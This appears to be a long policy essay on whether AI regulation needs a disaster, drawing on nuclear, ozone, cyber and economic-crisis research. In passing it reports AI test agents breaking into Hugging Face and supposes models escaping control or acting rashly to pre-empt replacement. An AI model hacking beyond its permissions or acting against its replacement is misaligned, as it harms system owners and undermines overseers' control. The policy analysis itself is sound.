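Even a reversible step needs someone who wants it, and many people who follow AI assume that only a disaster will supply the motive. The AI researcher David Krueger, who writes the newsletter The Real AI, argued in August 2026 that they are comparing AI with the wrong dangers. With most dangers, politicians could wait for a disaster because their own lives were not at stake. In his view, a single AI incident could kill everyone, including politicians, and nobody can count on a smaller accident coming first. He expects that officials who understood this would treat AI as seriously as a possible war.

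On this view, officials and the public are inattentive or misinformed rather than indifferent, so open letters and less harmful incidents can partly substitute for a disaster. One such incident occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Krueger also says concern about AI has grown very fast since the start of 2026, and job losses could add to the political pressure.

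Krueger's main comparison is with nuclear weapons. Governments understood how destructive these would be before anyone had detonated one. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete disarmament but disagreed on the details.

The history supports Krueger less than this suggests. Governments used their early understanding to build the bomb. The main proposal for international control, the American Baruch Plan, came in 1946, after atomic bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so it followed an enormous and visible harm. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) describes it as a plan to put all atomic energy under international control, with worldwide inspections and verified disarmament. The Soviet Union rejected the plan's conditions and had its own bomb by 1949.

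The dispute was mainly about the "details". The United States would give up its weapons only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first. Both governments understood the danger, but neither trusted the other enough to act first. Effective treaties came only after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The last one that limited the two largest arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026.

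This record still gives some support to the view that small steps can work. Fear of a future nuclear war was enough to prompt the treaties of the 1960s, though Hiroshima had already shown what the weapons did. The treaties were also partial. The 1963 test ban, for example, covered tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Countries adopted it, whereas an earlier plan to control everything at once had failed.

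Whether AI goes better depends on what officials fear. A country that fears a rival's bomb gains some safety by building its own, and one that fears a rival's AI may race for the same reason. But if officials believe that a capable enough system would escape its builder's control, they would not expect building it first to protect anyone. Each government would then have a reason to restrain its own companies, even without a treaty. Krueger's argument is much stronger if officials believe AI would escape control.

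Experts' understanding does not always produce law, either. By 2018 scientists broadly agreed that nobody should yet make heritable changes to human genes, but no binding rules enforced this. The GW Regulatory Studies Center recounts that China made the practice a crime only after a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies that year, an event that was alarming but killed nobody.

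### Steps that stall or get undone

The political scientist Giovanni Capoccia accepts that gradual change is common and sometimes profound, but objects in *When do institutions "bite"?* that writers on the subject concentrate on reformers and neglect the people who already hold power. Those people often control the timing of decisions. If a scandal puts reform on the agenda, they can promise action, set up a committee, wait until the public turns to other things, and then shelve the reform or adopt a cosmetic version.

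Capoccia draws his main examples from company law. After several French financial scandals in the 2000s, politicians called for tighter rules on executive pay, and the government repeatedly handed the matter to industry committees. Laws in 2005 and 2007 imposed only mild disclosure duties, and a 2009 law limited benefits only at companies that had received public money. In the Netherlands in the mid-1990s, the government proposed reducing the protection of large shareholders. It negotiated with managers' associations for two years and accepted a compromise close to their position. By then the press had lost interest, and lobbying stopped even the compromise from becoming law.

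AI rules are at least as technical as these, so politicians are likely to rely on industry experts to draft them. But the same tactic threatens reform after a disaster at least as much as it threatens small steps. The French companies could wait because the demand for reform came from public anger, which faded. A step that passes without public anger doesn't need that anger to last, though it does depend on who decides when it takes effect. A law that sets the date on which a duty begins takes that decision away from the companies, unless they can persuade legislators to move the date.

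Capoccia also argues that reinterpretation is difficult where several connected laws use the same categories. Since 1949 Germany has distinguished legitimate from illegitimate political activity in its rules on parties, public assembly and government jobs. Decades of controversy have hardly changed how the courts apply the distinction. AI law is too new to have settled categories like these, so reformers have more room to reinterpret it, and so do companies that want to weaken it.

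Opponents can also undo a reversible step. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) traces US rules on the government's own use of AI. In December 2020 the federal government required its agencies to list the AI systems they used. A 2024 memorandum added notice, the chance to opt out, human review and appeal for people affected by those systems. In April 2025 a new administration replaced the memorandum, keeping the lists, human oversight and appeals but dropping notice and the opt-out.

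About half of what the 2024 memorandum added survived a change of president, but the requirement to give people notice did not. That loss matters more than its share of the list suggests, because people are unlikely to appeal against an AI system's part in a decision if they don't know it had one. The requirement may have been dropped because it lacked the kind of supporters that Dewatripont and Roland advise reformers to create. People who receive a notice are scattered and have no organisation to defend it, whereas testing firms or insurers would have one.

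Counting the laws and orders that governments have adopted will overstate how far their small steps have gone, because some are never fully carried out. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of public records that could confirm implementation of fewer than 40 per cent of 45 federal AI requirements.

### Steps without visible results

Popper and Lindblom both rely on people being able to see what a step has done. *The Politics of Democracy*, a 1951 essay, describes Popper's method as a fight against the "greatest and most visible evils". Popper thought people could agree to fight misery more easily than to pursue happiness, because everybody knows misery from experience. But nobody has experienced an AI system escaping human control and killing millions of people.

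*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* attributes some of the reluctance to act to the large gap between the harm present systems do and the harm future ones might do. *If Anyone Builds It* argues, more pessimistically, that an AI able to kill everyone would not make the clumsy mistakes that let people shut it down in time. It concludes that any disaster people survive will almost certainly involve a weaker system, and that they may learn the wrong lesson from it.

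Successful safety rules are hard to see as well, since what they produce is the absence of an accident. The earlier trial can show how much this matters. Suppose a good reform shows its value during the trial only with probability v, and that otherwise voters stop it after losing 1. The trial is then worth

0.4 × (10v − (1 − v)) − 0.6 × 1 = 4.4v − 1

This is positive whenever v is above about 0.23, so voters should accept the trial even if a good reform would probably show no results. But if v is 0.25, the trial leads to a lasting reform only 10 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent when results are always visible. Under these assumptions, poor visibility is a bigger obstacle to later steps than to the first one.

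Reformers can improve the odds of deeper reform by choosing steps that produce evidence. A duty to test models before release creates a record of the dangerous behaviour testers found and how often developers fixed it, even in a year without accidents. By contrast, a power to block releases might go unused for years, and critics could call it useless.

Even with better evidence, piecemeal reform can be too slow. Popper's reformers can learn only from mistakes they survive, and the trial calculation leaves out any harm that AI does while the trial is running. Gaikwad and colleagues point to what the International AI Safety Report calls an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early can entrench rules that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Three steps taken one after another, each with a two-year trial, take six years. If a dangerous system arrives in the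 third year, the government will have completed only the first step.

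## The case for building institutions early and using them when a crisis comes

A third group thinks calm years and crises allow different kinds of reform. In calm years a government can hire specialists, collect information and draft rules, because these steps cost companies little. A crisis makes legislators willing to give the specialists real authority, and the government can then act within weeks on plans that took years to write.

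### The policy window

The theory behind this view comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who studied the US federal government in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon described three "streams" that run largely independently. The problem stream contains the conditions officials believe they must act on, often because of an accident or an alarming statistic. The policy stream contains the proposals specialists have developed and think feasible. The political stream consists of the public mood, election results and pressure from organised interests. When all three come together, a policy window opens and a large change can pass. The window soon closes because attention moves on. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who keep a proposal ready and attach it to a problem at the right moment.

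Suppose a town's engineers drew up a plan for a flood barrier ten years ago. After a flood, the council can vote on that plan within a month. Without a plan, the council would spend a year commissioning one, and by then voters would be worried about something else.

In Kingdon's account, a crisis can open a window for policy change, but so can an election or the scheduled renewal of a law. His theory therefore allows for deep reform without a crisis, though it implies that a crisis will achieve little if nobody has a proposal ready.

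*The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay that applies Kingdon to AI advocacy, gives an example from US cybersecurity. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission published more than 80 recommendations. Nine months later the public learned that hackers had attacked government networks through software from the company SolarWinds. The commission's work then shaped a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and the government carried out about 80 per cent of the recommendations over five years. The SolarWinds hack wasn't the only crisis behind these changes, since the Colonial Pipeline attack came between the hack and the law.

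### Nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979 a cooling fault and operators' mistakes melted part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but confused official statements and the discovery of safety violations frightened the public. President Carter set up a commission, and its report led the US nuclear regulator to change its rules on operator training and emergency planning. In December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares the results with all the operators, so those running a plant badly face pressure from their peers.

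No treaty followed the accident, which harmed nobody abroad and exposed faults that American regulators could fix themselves. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body that sets voluntary safety standards, began offering safety reviews of plants in 1982, but only at a government's request.

Chernobyl was different because the fallout crossed borders. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government admitted it only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. No treaty required it to warn its neighbours. Within five months, governments adopted two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them.

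The IAEA made this speed possible. The Soviet Union was already a member, both sides in the Cold War trusted the agency's experts, and its staff could draft treaties as well as analyse reactors. By comparison, the UN convention on the law of the sea took nine years to negotiate, and even the fast-tracked treaty banning landmines took 14 months. Nuclear operators also formed a world association modelled on the American institute created after Three Mile Island.

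The two conventions were modest, however. They required governments to share information and set rules for requesting help, but they gave no international body the power to inspect or shut down a reactor.

The same agency was available in 2011, when a tsunami wrecked the reactors at Fukushima in Japan, but governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Most of the harm fell inside Japan, and the notification treaty missing in 1986 was already in place. An agency's ability to draft treaties quickly helps only when governments want a treaty.

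### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. The chemical industry fought off regulation for about ten years. During that time the UN Environment Programme built a framework for negotiations, and DuPont, a leading manufacturer, developed profitable substitutes. When scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, most of what a treaty needed was in place. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

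The Montreal Protocol began with limited cuts to ozone-depleting chemicals, allowed governments to tighten them, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The world has now phased out 98 per cent of these chemicals compared with 1990 levels.

The ozone treaties are the strongest example in favor of building institutions early, and they are a deeper reform than the nuclear conventions because they limit what a whole industry may produce. But the ozone hole was a warning rather than a crisis, so this example shows that preparation can work without a disaster. The change in DuPont's commercial interests may have mattered as much as the hole. AI has no obvious equivalent to that change, since no substitute product would let frontier developers earn as much while building less capable models.

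### WannaCry and COVID-19

Wilkinson and colleagues compare two more recent crises. In May 2017 the ransomware program WannaCry, which locked files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service 92 million pounds. Britain had recently created a National Cyber Security Centre, whose technical reputation allowed it to coordinate the response, and the government later centralised its handling of cyber emergencies. No international body was in a similar position to coordinate a response, and international rules changed little.

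COVID-19 did far more damage, with over 7 million recorded deaths, but governments argued about the origin of the virus and the World Health Organization could not compel them to cooperate. The Pandemic Agreement of 2025 took more than three years to negotiate, and the organisation still has no direct power to enforce it. A larger crisis therefore does not reliably lead to more reform.

### Too early or too late

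People who want to build institutions for AI before a crisis are trying to escape the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and acting too late. David Collingridge described an older form of it in 1980, in which a technology is hard to change by the time anyone knows what harm it does.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) give American examples of rules that came too early. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 regulated home taping shortly before personal computers made most of it obsolete. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only AI models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than 6 million dollars. Changing the threshold would have taken a new bill. Earlier drafts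 had left the definition to a regulator, and Winter and Bullock think the fixed figure was probably meant to reassure start-ups. If so, the threshold that would have made the law outdated was one of the concessions made to get it through the legislature.

Winter and Bullock point out that governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design lawful powers. A government that waits until the danger is obvious may act too late, or act quickly and badly.

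### Preparing to regulate AI

Winter and Bullock's answer is to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend the time getting ready for it. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), their institute's announcement of the essay, describes the aim as preserving democratic governments' ability to make good decisions as circumstances change. The argument has four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that AI will transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, within ten years.
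- Nobody knows what such systems will do or how best to govern them.
- A technology with such large military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
- The capacity to oversee it takes years to build.

Without the last assumption, a government could simply wait.

Most of the measures Winter and Bullock propose would give governments information or staff. Developers would report safety tests to a federal agency and publish their safety policies, and the law would protect employees who report dangers. Governments would pay more for experts and fund more testing of models. Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned US reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They call the strategy radical because it would have governments accept almost any financial cost, even for a measure with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing.

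A simple calculation shows when this beats the alternatives. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a dangerous kind of AI appears, and that it then does harm h for every year without suitable rules. A government that regulates now prevents the harm, but loses 20 in forgone benefits if the danger never comes. A government that waits takes three years to respond. A government that prepares pays 2 now and takes one year. The expected costs are:

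| Harm per year (h) | Regulate now: 0.7 × 20 | Wait: 0.3 × 3h | Prepare: 2 + 0.3h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 60 | 14 | 54 | 20 |

Preparing gives the smallest expected loss when h, the harm from a single year of uncontrolled AI, is between about 3.3 and 40. If h is higher, the government should regulate now, assuming that early rules work. But suppose there is a probability m that early rules miss the real danger, leaving the government as slow as if it had waited. The expected loss from regulating now is then 14 + 0.9mh, which can be smaller than the loss from preparing only if m is below one third. So someone who favours strict rules today has to believe both that the first year could be extremely harmful and that people can already write rules that would prevent most of the harm.

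Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to negotiate "off-the-shelf" treaties now and adopt them when politics allows. States would settle the scope and main obligations in advance and divide the text into modules, so that they could pick the parts that fit the emergency. Agreeing on a text should be easier for governments than signing a treaty, because the text doesn't bind them yet. The paper's example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol to chemicals called hydrofluorocarbons. A US-led draft had been ready for years before enough countries supported it. The amendment didn't need a disaster to pass, so it supports early drafting but provides little evidence about crises.

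Within each country, Wilkinson and colleagues would give AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models, a formal role in emergencies. Triggers written in advance would activate temporary powers to demand data or restrict how a system operates, subject to judicial limits. They also recommend shutdown mechanisms inside AI systems and emergency lines between governments, like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington. They describe this approach as second-best because reaching agreement without a crisis would be better.

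The two proposals differ on emergency powers. Winter and Bullock favor conditional rules but deliberately leave broader emergency powers off their list. They write that the US Department of War appears to have abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation, though they admit that a government might need the same powers in a real emergency. A trigger reduces the risk of abuse only if someone independent of the government decides when its conditions are met. A reader's comment on Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, gives a reason to doubt that the United States has anyone that independent. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, which has often acted as the technology regulator, at will.

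Critics also worry that a regulator given new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that powers to collect information are hard to abuse. This is fair, but it also means that most of their measures stop short of deep reform. A government with excellent testers still needs a law before it can block a release. Legislators could pass that law early and have its powers take effect only under a set condition. This should provoke less opposition than an immediate power, since companies that never expect to meet the condition lose little by accepting it.

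### Misread and exploited crises

Institutions built in calm years may not last until a crisis. *The Pre-Positioning Problem* lists several US bodies that have shrunk or closed, including a cyber incident review board that the government dissolved in the middle of an investigation.

A crisis also helps whoever has a plan ready, whether or not the plan fits the crisis. Surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. More than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists now work on AI, so the industry's proposals may be the ones that are ready when an AI crisis comes.

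The worry that a disaster would make AI developers hurry has a precedent. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, frightened Americans responded with a race, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. An AI disaster that people blamed on China could have the same effect.

Smaller incidents are easy to misread because they do little harm. One person concludes that disaster was close, and another that the safeguards worked. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* attributes part of the difference to how incidents are presented. Several serious AI incidents had drawn little reaction in the nine months before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but the break-in brought letters from members of Congress and fifteen state attorneys general. A safety researcher quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) called it a wake-up call. *What Makes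 a Warning Shot?* suggests that officials noticed partly because the AI companies themselves stressed that it mattered.

### Whether warnings will help

*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) argues that COVID-19 had already tested whether warnings lead to reform. The pandemic killed millions, yet governments still had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. Few people profit from that research, whereas large commercial interests favour rapid AI development, so Soares saw little reason to expect governments to succeed at the harder problem if they had failed at the easier one. The United States took a partial step in May 2025, five years after the pandemic began, when an executive order restricted federal funding for the most dangerous experiments.

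Replies to the post pointed out that COVID-19 is a single case, and that governments had banned CFCs and chemical weapons and slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Other commenters answered that bans succeed when few people badly want what is being banned. Chemical weapons had limited military value and CFCs had substitutes, but AI is useful and very profitable. A more promising reply is that governments respond better when they already know how to carry out the remedy. The US government, for instance, already had sanctions and antitrust law. This supports preparing early, because officials who have practised testing models and collecting reports can do more of both after a shock. Another commenter said that warnings might matter mainly by persuading AI companies to adopt safety techniques, whatever governments did.

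These replies assume that a warning will come in time. *If Anyone Builds It* doubts this, as did early writers on AI safety such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives reasons to think that warnings are now more likely than those early writers expected. Developers replace their models often, so a model that expects replacement might attempt something rash before it can succeed. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one could overestimate its abilities and fail in public. These reasons don't show that the most dangerous failure will come last. Someone could still use an AI to make a biological weapon before any smaller attack had moved a legislature to act, and a plan that releases authority only after a crisis would not protect the victims of the biological attack.

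### A few cases, chosen by hand

The historical evidence for this view is also thin. Wilkinson and colleagues draw lessons from WannaCry, COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crisis, which they selected because the responses differed. They conclude that lasting reform is most likely when the problem is undeniable, the harm falls equally on the major powers, the field has respected experts and a suitable institution already exists. Three cases can show at most three of the 16 possible combinations of these conditions being present or absent.

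Chernobyl, which the same paper counts as a success, does not fit well. The harm fell mainly on the Soviet Union and its neighbours and hardly touched the United States. Everyone could also blame one government, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is one reason crises like COVID-19 produce little reform. Yet the conventions passed within five months. Three Mile Island raises a different problem, because the American industry created its inspection institute from nothing in about nine months.

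A fair test would also include well-prepared institutions that went through a crisis but gained no new authority, unprepared governments that still reformed successfully, and governments that gained new powers without a crisis.

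## Whether crises produce more reform than calm years

Since the 1990s, economists have tested whether countries reform more after a crisis than at other times. Nearly all of these tests concern economic crises and economic policy, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

### The crossover test

Some recovery after a very bad year is weak evidence of reform, because extreme conditions rarely last. Easterly and Drazen therefore looked for crossovers, in which the country that starts out worse ends up better off. If one country has inflation of 1,000 per cent a year and another has 40 per cent, a drift back towards normal might bring them to 200 and 30 per cent, with the first still worse off. In a crossover, the first country ends up with the lower rate, say 10 per cent against 35. This suggests that the extreme episode led to a change of policy and the moderate one did not.

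Easterly and Drazen found crossovers for inflation and for the black-market premium, which is how much more foreign currency costs on the black market than at the official rate. They found none for budget deficits, current-account deficits (when a country spends more abroad than it earns there) or shrinking economies. Large deficits tended to attract foreign aid instead of reform, according to the literature survey in *What Determines the Likelihood of Structural Reforms?* (Agnello, Castro and colleagues, 2014). The war-of-attrition model would predict this, since aid makes it easier for each group to keep waiting.

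Easterly and Drazen measured results rather than government actions, so a crossover in inflation in their test could reflect either a deep reform, such as making the central bank independent, or a well-timed budget.

### Seventy countries before and after a crisis

Later researchers measured policies directly. *Policies in Hard Times* (Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues, 2021) covers 70 countries between 1973 and 2006. Its 306 crises include 107 banking crises, 106 bouts of inflation of at least 20 per cent, 68 defaults on foreign debt and 25 on domestic debt. It measures reform with seven indices from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), each of which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a government frees a sector such as trade or banking from state control.

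For each index they estimated

Y_it = α + β × PostCrisis_it + ρ_i + γ_t + ε_it

Y_it is the score of country i in year t. PostCrisis_it equals 1 in the year a crisis starts and the four years after it, and 0 otherwise. ρ_i accounts for permanent differences between countries, γ_t accounts for changes common to all countries in year t, and ε_it is the unexplained remainder. β is the effect of a crisis. If a country's score rises by 0.10 after a crisis while scores elsewhere rise by 0.15, β is −0.05, even though the country has reformed.

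The term for each year matters because governments in many parts of the world opened their markets in the early 1990s. A country that had a debt crisis in 1989 and cut its tariffs in 1992 may have been following that trend rather than responding to its crisis.

| Index | Effect of a crisis in democracies | Effect of a crisis in autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | +0.005 | −0.014 |
| Trade tariffs | +0.014 | +0.012 |
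| Payments for foreign trade | −0.022 | −0.072* |
| Telecoms and electricity | −0.014 | −0.012 |
| Banking | −0.019 | −0.077* |
| Securities markets | −0.004 | −0.064* |
| Movement of capital across borders | −0.028 | −0.080* |

An asterisk marks an effect that is statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5 per cent level. No effect in democracies has one. The estimates for democracies are also precise enough to make a large benefit implausible. Adding two standard errors to each gives roughly the largest plausible gain, which never exceeds about 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1.

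Autocracies reversed reforms in four of the seven areas. The drop in banking equals about 17 per cent of the average banking score. The size of these reversals is less certain than their direction. When Gokmen and colleagues accounted for how far each country had already reformed before the crisis, the effect on capital movements in autocracies shrank from −0.080 to −0.021.

They explain the results with a model in which a swing group of voters supports reform in normal times because its savings will carry it through the early costs. In a crisis the savings are gone and the group opposes reform. This is the opposite of the effect in Fernandez and Rodrik's 100-person example, where losses under the old policy made uncertain voters more willing to change it. Both effects seem possible, and which is stronger would depend on whether people believe the reform will end the crisis soon enough to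 help them.

In democracies, a crisis also brings outside pressure for market reform. A crisis made a democracy about 12 percentage points more likely to be under an IMF programme, and the IMF usually asks for market reforms in return for its loans. Gokmen and colleagues suggest that this pressure and domestic resistance to reform roughly cancel out. Autocrats instead risk losing their supporters in business, so they protect those supporters from competition.

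In the same data, crises did make one deep reform more likely, the move from autocracy to democracy. In the five years after a crisis, a country's chance of making that move in a given year rose by 2 percentage points, compared with an average of about 2 per cent across the whole sample. Few reforms do more to change who holds authority. The autocracies that rolled back their market reforms were the ones whose rulers stayed in power.

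### Crises weaken the governments that would have to reform

*Resolving Debt Overhang* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2014) compares politics in the five years before and after financial crises. After a banking crisis, the governing parties' share of the vote fell by more than 6 percentage points, from an average of 56 per cent, and the opposition's share rose by about 8 points. New governments were weaker too, so the fall was not simply due to voters punishing whoever was in office. In surveys of about 250,000 people in 60 countries, the share who placed themselves in the political centre fell after three of the four kinds of crisis.

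Part of the explanation may be the conflict between lenders and borrowers. A bank that could easily forgive a bad loan in a boom might be ruined by the same loss in a slump, just when the borrower is least able to pay. Each side then has more to lose from a compromise, so a reform that divides the losses becomes harder to pass.

Mian and colleagues then tested whether reform slowed down as a result. They combined four kinds of crisis with seven financial policies, for 28 comparisons. Policy changed by a statistically significant amount in 16 of them, but the changes were small, mostly well below 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, and some went towards more state control. By comparison, adopting Basel I, the first international agreement on how much capital banks must hold, moves the index of bank supervision by about 0.33.

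They were less sure about rare, large reforms. In their data a large policy change happened in about 4 per cent of years, and the estimates of how a crisis changes that figure are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable increase. They describe the evidence for gridlock as "less clear-cut" than the evidence for polarisation. Agnello and colleagues found that divided legislatures made no significant difference to most reforms.

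Mian and colleagues also looked at the legal rights of lenders when a borrower goes bankrupt. These rules determine what one citizen can compel another to do, so changing them is a fairly deep reform. They found only 20 changes between 1978 and 2002. Countries weakened lenders' rights in twelve cases, often after a severe crisis. Sweden and Finland did so after the Nordic banking crisis of the early 1990s, and Indonesia and Thailand after the Asian crisis of 1997–98. Countries strengthened lenders' rights in eight cases, six of them in economies such as Romania and Lithuania that were rewriting their laws after communism. Crises may therefore matter more for this kind of law than for the average economic policy, though 20 cases are too few to estimate how much more.

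### Studies that find more reform after a crisis

Several researchers have found more support for the idea that crises produce reform. In *Do crises promote the extent of economic liberalization?*, Pitlik and Wirth (2003) measured liberalisation with an index of economic freedom from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian research organisation that favours free markets. They found that deep crises of inflation or growth led to more liberalisation, while moderate crises had little or no effect. Their results agree with Easterly and Drazen's on inflation but not on growth.

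*How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Crisis* (Fidrmuc and Tichit, 2012) studied 29 post-communist countries between 1990 and 2008, measuring each country's crisis by how far its output had fallen since 1989. Countries with deeper slumps later made faster progress on all eight of the market reforms tracked, including freeing prices and privatising small firms. But deeper slumps went with slower progress towards democracy, a relationship that began to reverse only once output had fallen by about 40 per cent.

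This is good evidence that depth matters, but most of the 29 countries had a severe slump, and all of them were leaving a planned economy. The results show which of these countries reformed fastest, but they can't show whether a country with a working economy and a stable government would have reformed at all in calm years.

Agnello and colleagues examined 60 countries between 1980 and 2005 and found that debt crises made financial and banking reforms more likely, as did recessions, especially in rich countries. Their findings are hard to reconcile with those of Gokmen and colleagues, whose research covers many of the same years and kinds of policy.

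The counting rule used by Agnello and colleagues may explain part of the difference. They recorded a reform whenever an index rose by more than 0.05 in a year. If a country opened its capital markets by 0.10 after a crisis and closed them by 0.10 two years later, that would count as one reform, but the country's five-year average would show almost no change. The rule cannot be the whole explanation, because Gokmen and colleagues also found large upward moves less likely after a crisis. The model used by Agnello and colleagues also has no separate term for each year, so worldwide trends could distort their result more easily.

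The 0.05 threshold is also low. Agnello and colleagues counted 345 financial reforms, several per country, and many of these must have changed settings rather than authority.

Campos, Hsiao and Nugent (2010), in *Crises, What Crises?*, used data on about 100 countries from 1960 to 2000 and found that political crises did more than economic ones to bring about reforms of trade and labour markets. They explain in Credit Writedowns' *Do economic crises lead to policy reform?* (2011) that they chose these two areas because both are hard to reform. In an earlier version of their paper, they found that the effects differed a good deal between regions of the world.

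If this is right, the harm a crisis does may matter less for reform than the threat it poses to those in power. A government that frees trade because it fears losing office is responding more to a threatened crisis than to an actual one. For AI, a large public movement would then be at least as promising a source of reform as an accident, although the political crises in these data involved far more than petitions and open letters.

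### Market reforms are not regulators

Most of these indices measure how far a government has withdrawn from the economy, but people who want institutions for AI are asking governments to take on new powers. If a crisis led a state to regulate more, that response would appear in much of this research as a failure to reform.

The IMF's banking index can fail to register reforms that move its score in opposite directions. An independent bank supervisor raises the score, because the index treats good supervision as part of a well-run market. State ownership of banks and controls on lending lower it. If a government responded to a crash by nationalising its failing banks and creating a powerful supervisor, its score might not change, even though it had made two deep reforms.

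*Financial Crises and Liberalization* (Saka, Campos and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to separating the two. It uses data on 94 countries up to 2015, a period that includes the global financial crisis, and reverses the sign of the supervision index so that stronger supervision counts as more state intervention. It also allows each country its own long-term trend, because countries that had crises were already less liberalised.

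On average, a crisis lowered a country's financial liberalisation score by about 0.03, compared with an average score of 0.58. Defaults on government debt had the largest effect, at 0.064, followed by currency crises at 0.036 and banking crises at 0.021. Governments took over banks and restricted the movement of money. After a banking crisis, these measures lasted three or four years, and the countries caught up with other countries within about six years. They sold the banks back to private owners and in some cases liberalised slightly more than before the crisis.

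Bank supervision, the part most like an AI regulator, hardly changed after a banking crisis. There was weak evidence that governments relaxed it some years later, and Saka and colleagues suspect this was due to lobbying once the public had forgotten the harm. They found no clear effect of crises on any of these policies in the European Union, though that sample was small. A few countries may have built strong supervisors after a crash, but the average suggests that such countries are unusual and that emergency powers tend to expire.

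It is also hard to define a crisis. Mahmalat and Curran (2018), in a review of research on the crisis hypothesis, argue that fixed numerical thresholds ignore how a society perceives its own situation and the cost of reform. Gokmen and colleagues, for example, count inflation of 20 per cent as a crisis. Germans would probably agree, but in Brazil, where prices more than doubled every year for much of the 1980s, 20 per cent would have been a great improvement. If voters respond to perceptions, a threshold that groups both countries together will obscure any real effect. The weak evidence for the crisis hypothesis might therefore partly reflect bad measurement. But the hypothesis also becomes harder to test, because researchers would need to know how frightened people were before they knew whether a reform had followed.

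### Counting only the reforms that happened

Examples of reform after a crisis are easy to find. In *Crises, Reforms and Ideology*, Fidrmuc and Mayes mention Deng Xiaoping's opening of the Chinese economy in 1978, after the disasters of the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution, and the changes in Latin America and Eastern Europe after years of inflation or stagnation. Such examples can make a link between crisis and reform look obvious even where none exists.

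Take 100 invented five-year periods, drawn from many countries. A crisis came shortly before 60 of them, and the other 40 were calm.

| | Deep reform | No deep reform | Total | Share with reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a crisis | 12 | 48 | 60 | 20% |
| Calm | 8 | 32 | 40 | 20% |

Reform followed 12 of 60 crises and occurred in 8 of 40 calm periods, a rate of 20 per cent in both cases. A historian who studies only the 20 reforms will notice that 12 of them, or 60 per cent, followed a crisis, and may conclude that crises drive reform. Few books cover the 48 crises that led to no reform, and none cover the 32 calm periods without one.

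The same list of 20 reforms could arise whether crises raise the chance of reform, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how many calm periods passed without reform. With 152 such periods instead of 32, the rate of reform in calm periods would be 8 in 160, or 5 per cent, and a crisis would make reform four times as likely. With only 12, the rate would be 8 in 20, or 40 per cent, and a crisis would halve the chance of reform.

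Crises are so common that a reform can easily follow one by coincidence. In the data used by Gokmen and colleagues, 56 per cent of country-years fell within five years of the start of a financial crisis, so a reform placed at random in those data would have counted as following a crisis more often than not. Requiring that the adopters cited the crisis removes only some of these coincidences.

### Which version of the claim survives

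A crisis is clearly not enough to produce reform. The democracies that Gokmen and colleagues studied did not liberalise any faster after a crisis. Easterly and Drazen found that countries with the worst deficits or the most sharply shrinking economies did not later do better than countries with milder problems.

The average country's market-reform scores were already rising in the ten years before a crisis, which is evidence against the claim that a crisis is *necessary* for such reforms. These studies can't be used to tell whether deep reforms need a crisis, because they mostly measure tariffs, interest-rate rules and other policies that governments adjust within existing authority. Historical cases are a better test for deep reforms.

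The evidence supports only a narrow form of the claim that crises make reform *more likely*. The claim has support for very high inflation, for the depth of the slump after communism and for transitions to democracy, and Campos and colleagues' results extend it to political crises. It has little support for ordinary financial crises in democracies, the cases closest to the governments that would regulate most frontier AI developers. Hyperinflation hurts almost everyone at once, and economists broadly agree on how to stop it. A banking collapse sets lenders against borrowers, and voters disagree about who caused it. An AI disaster could hurt as widely as hyperinflation, but if people disputed its cause and remedy, as they do after a banking collapse, these studies give little reason to expect deep reform.

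## Constitutional change with and without crisis

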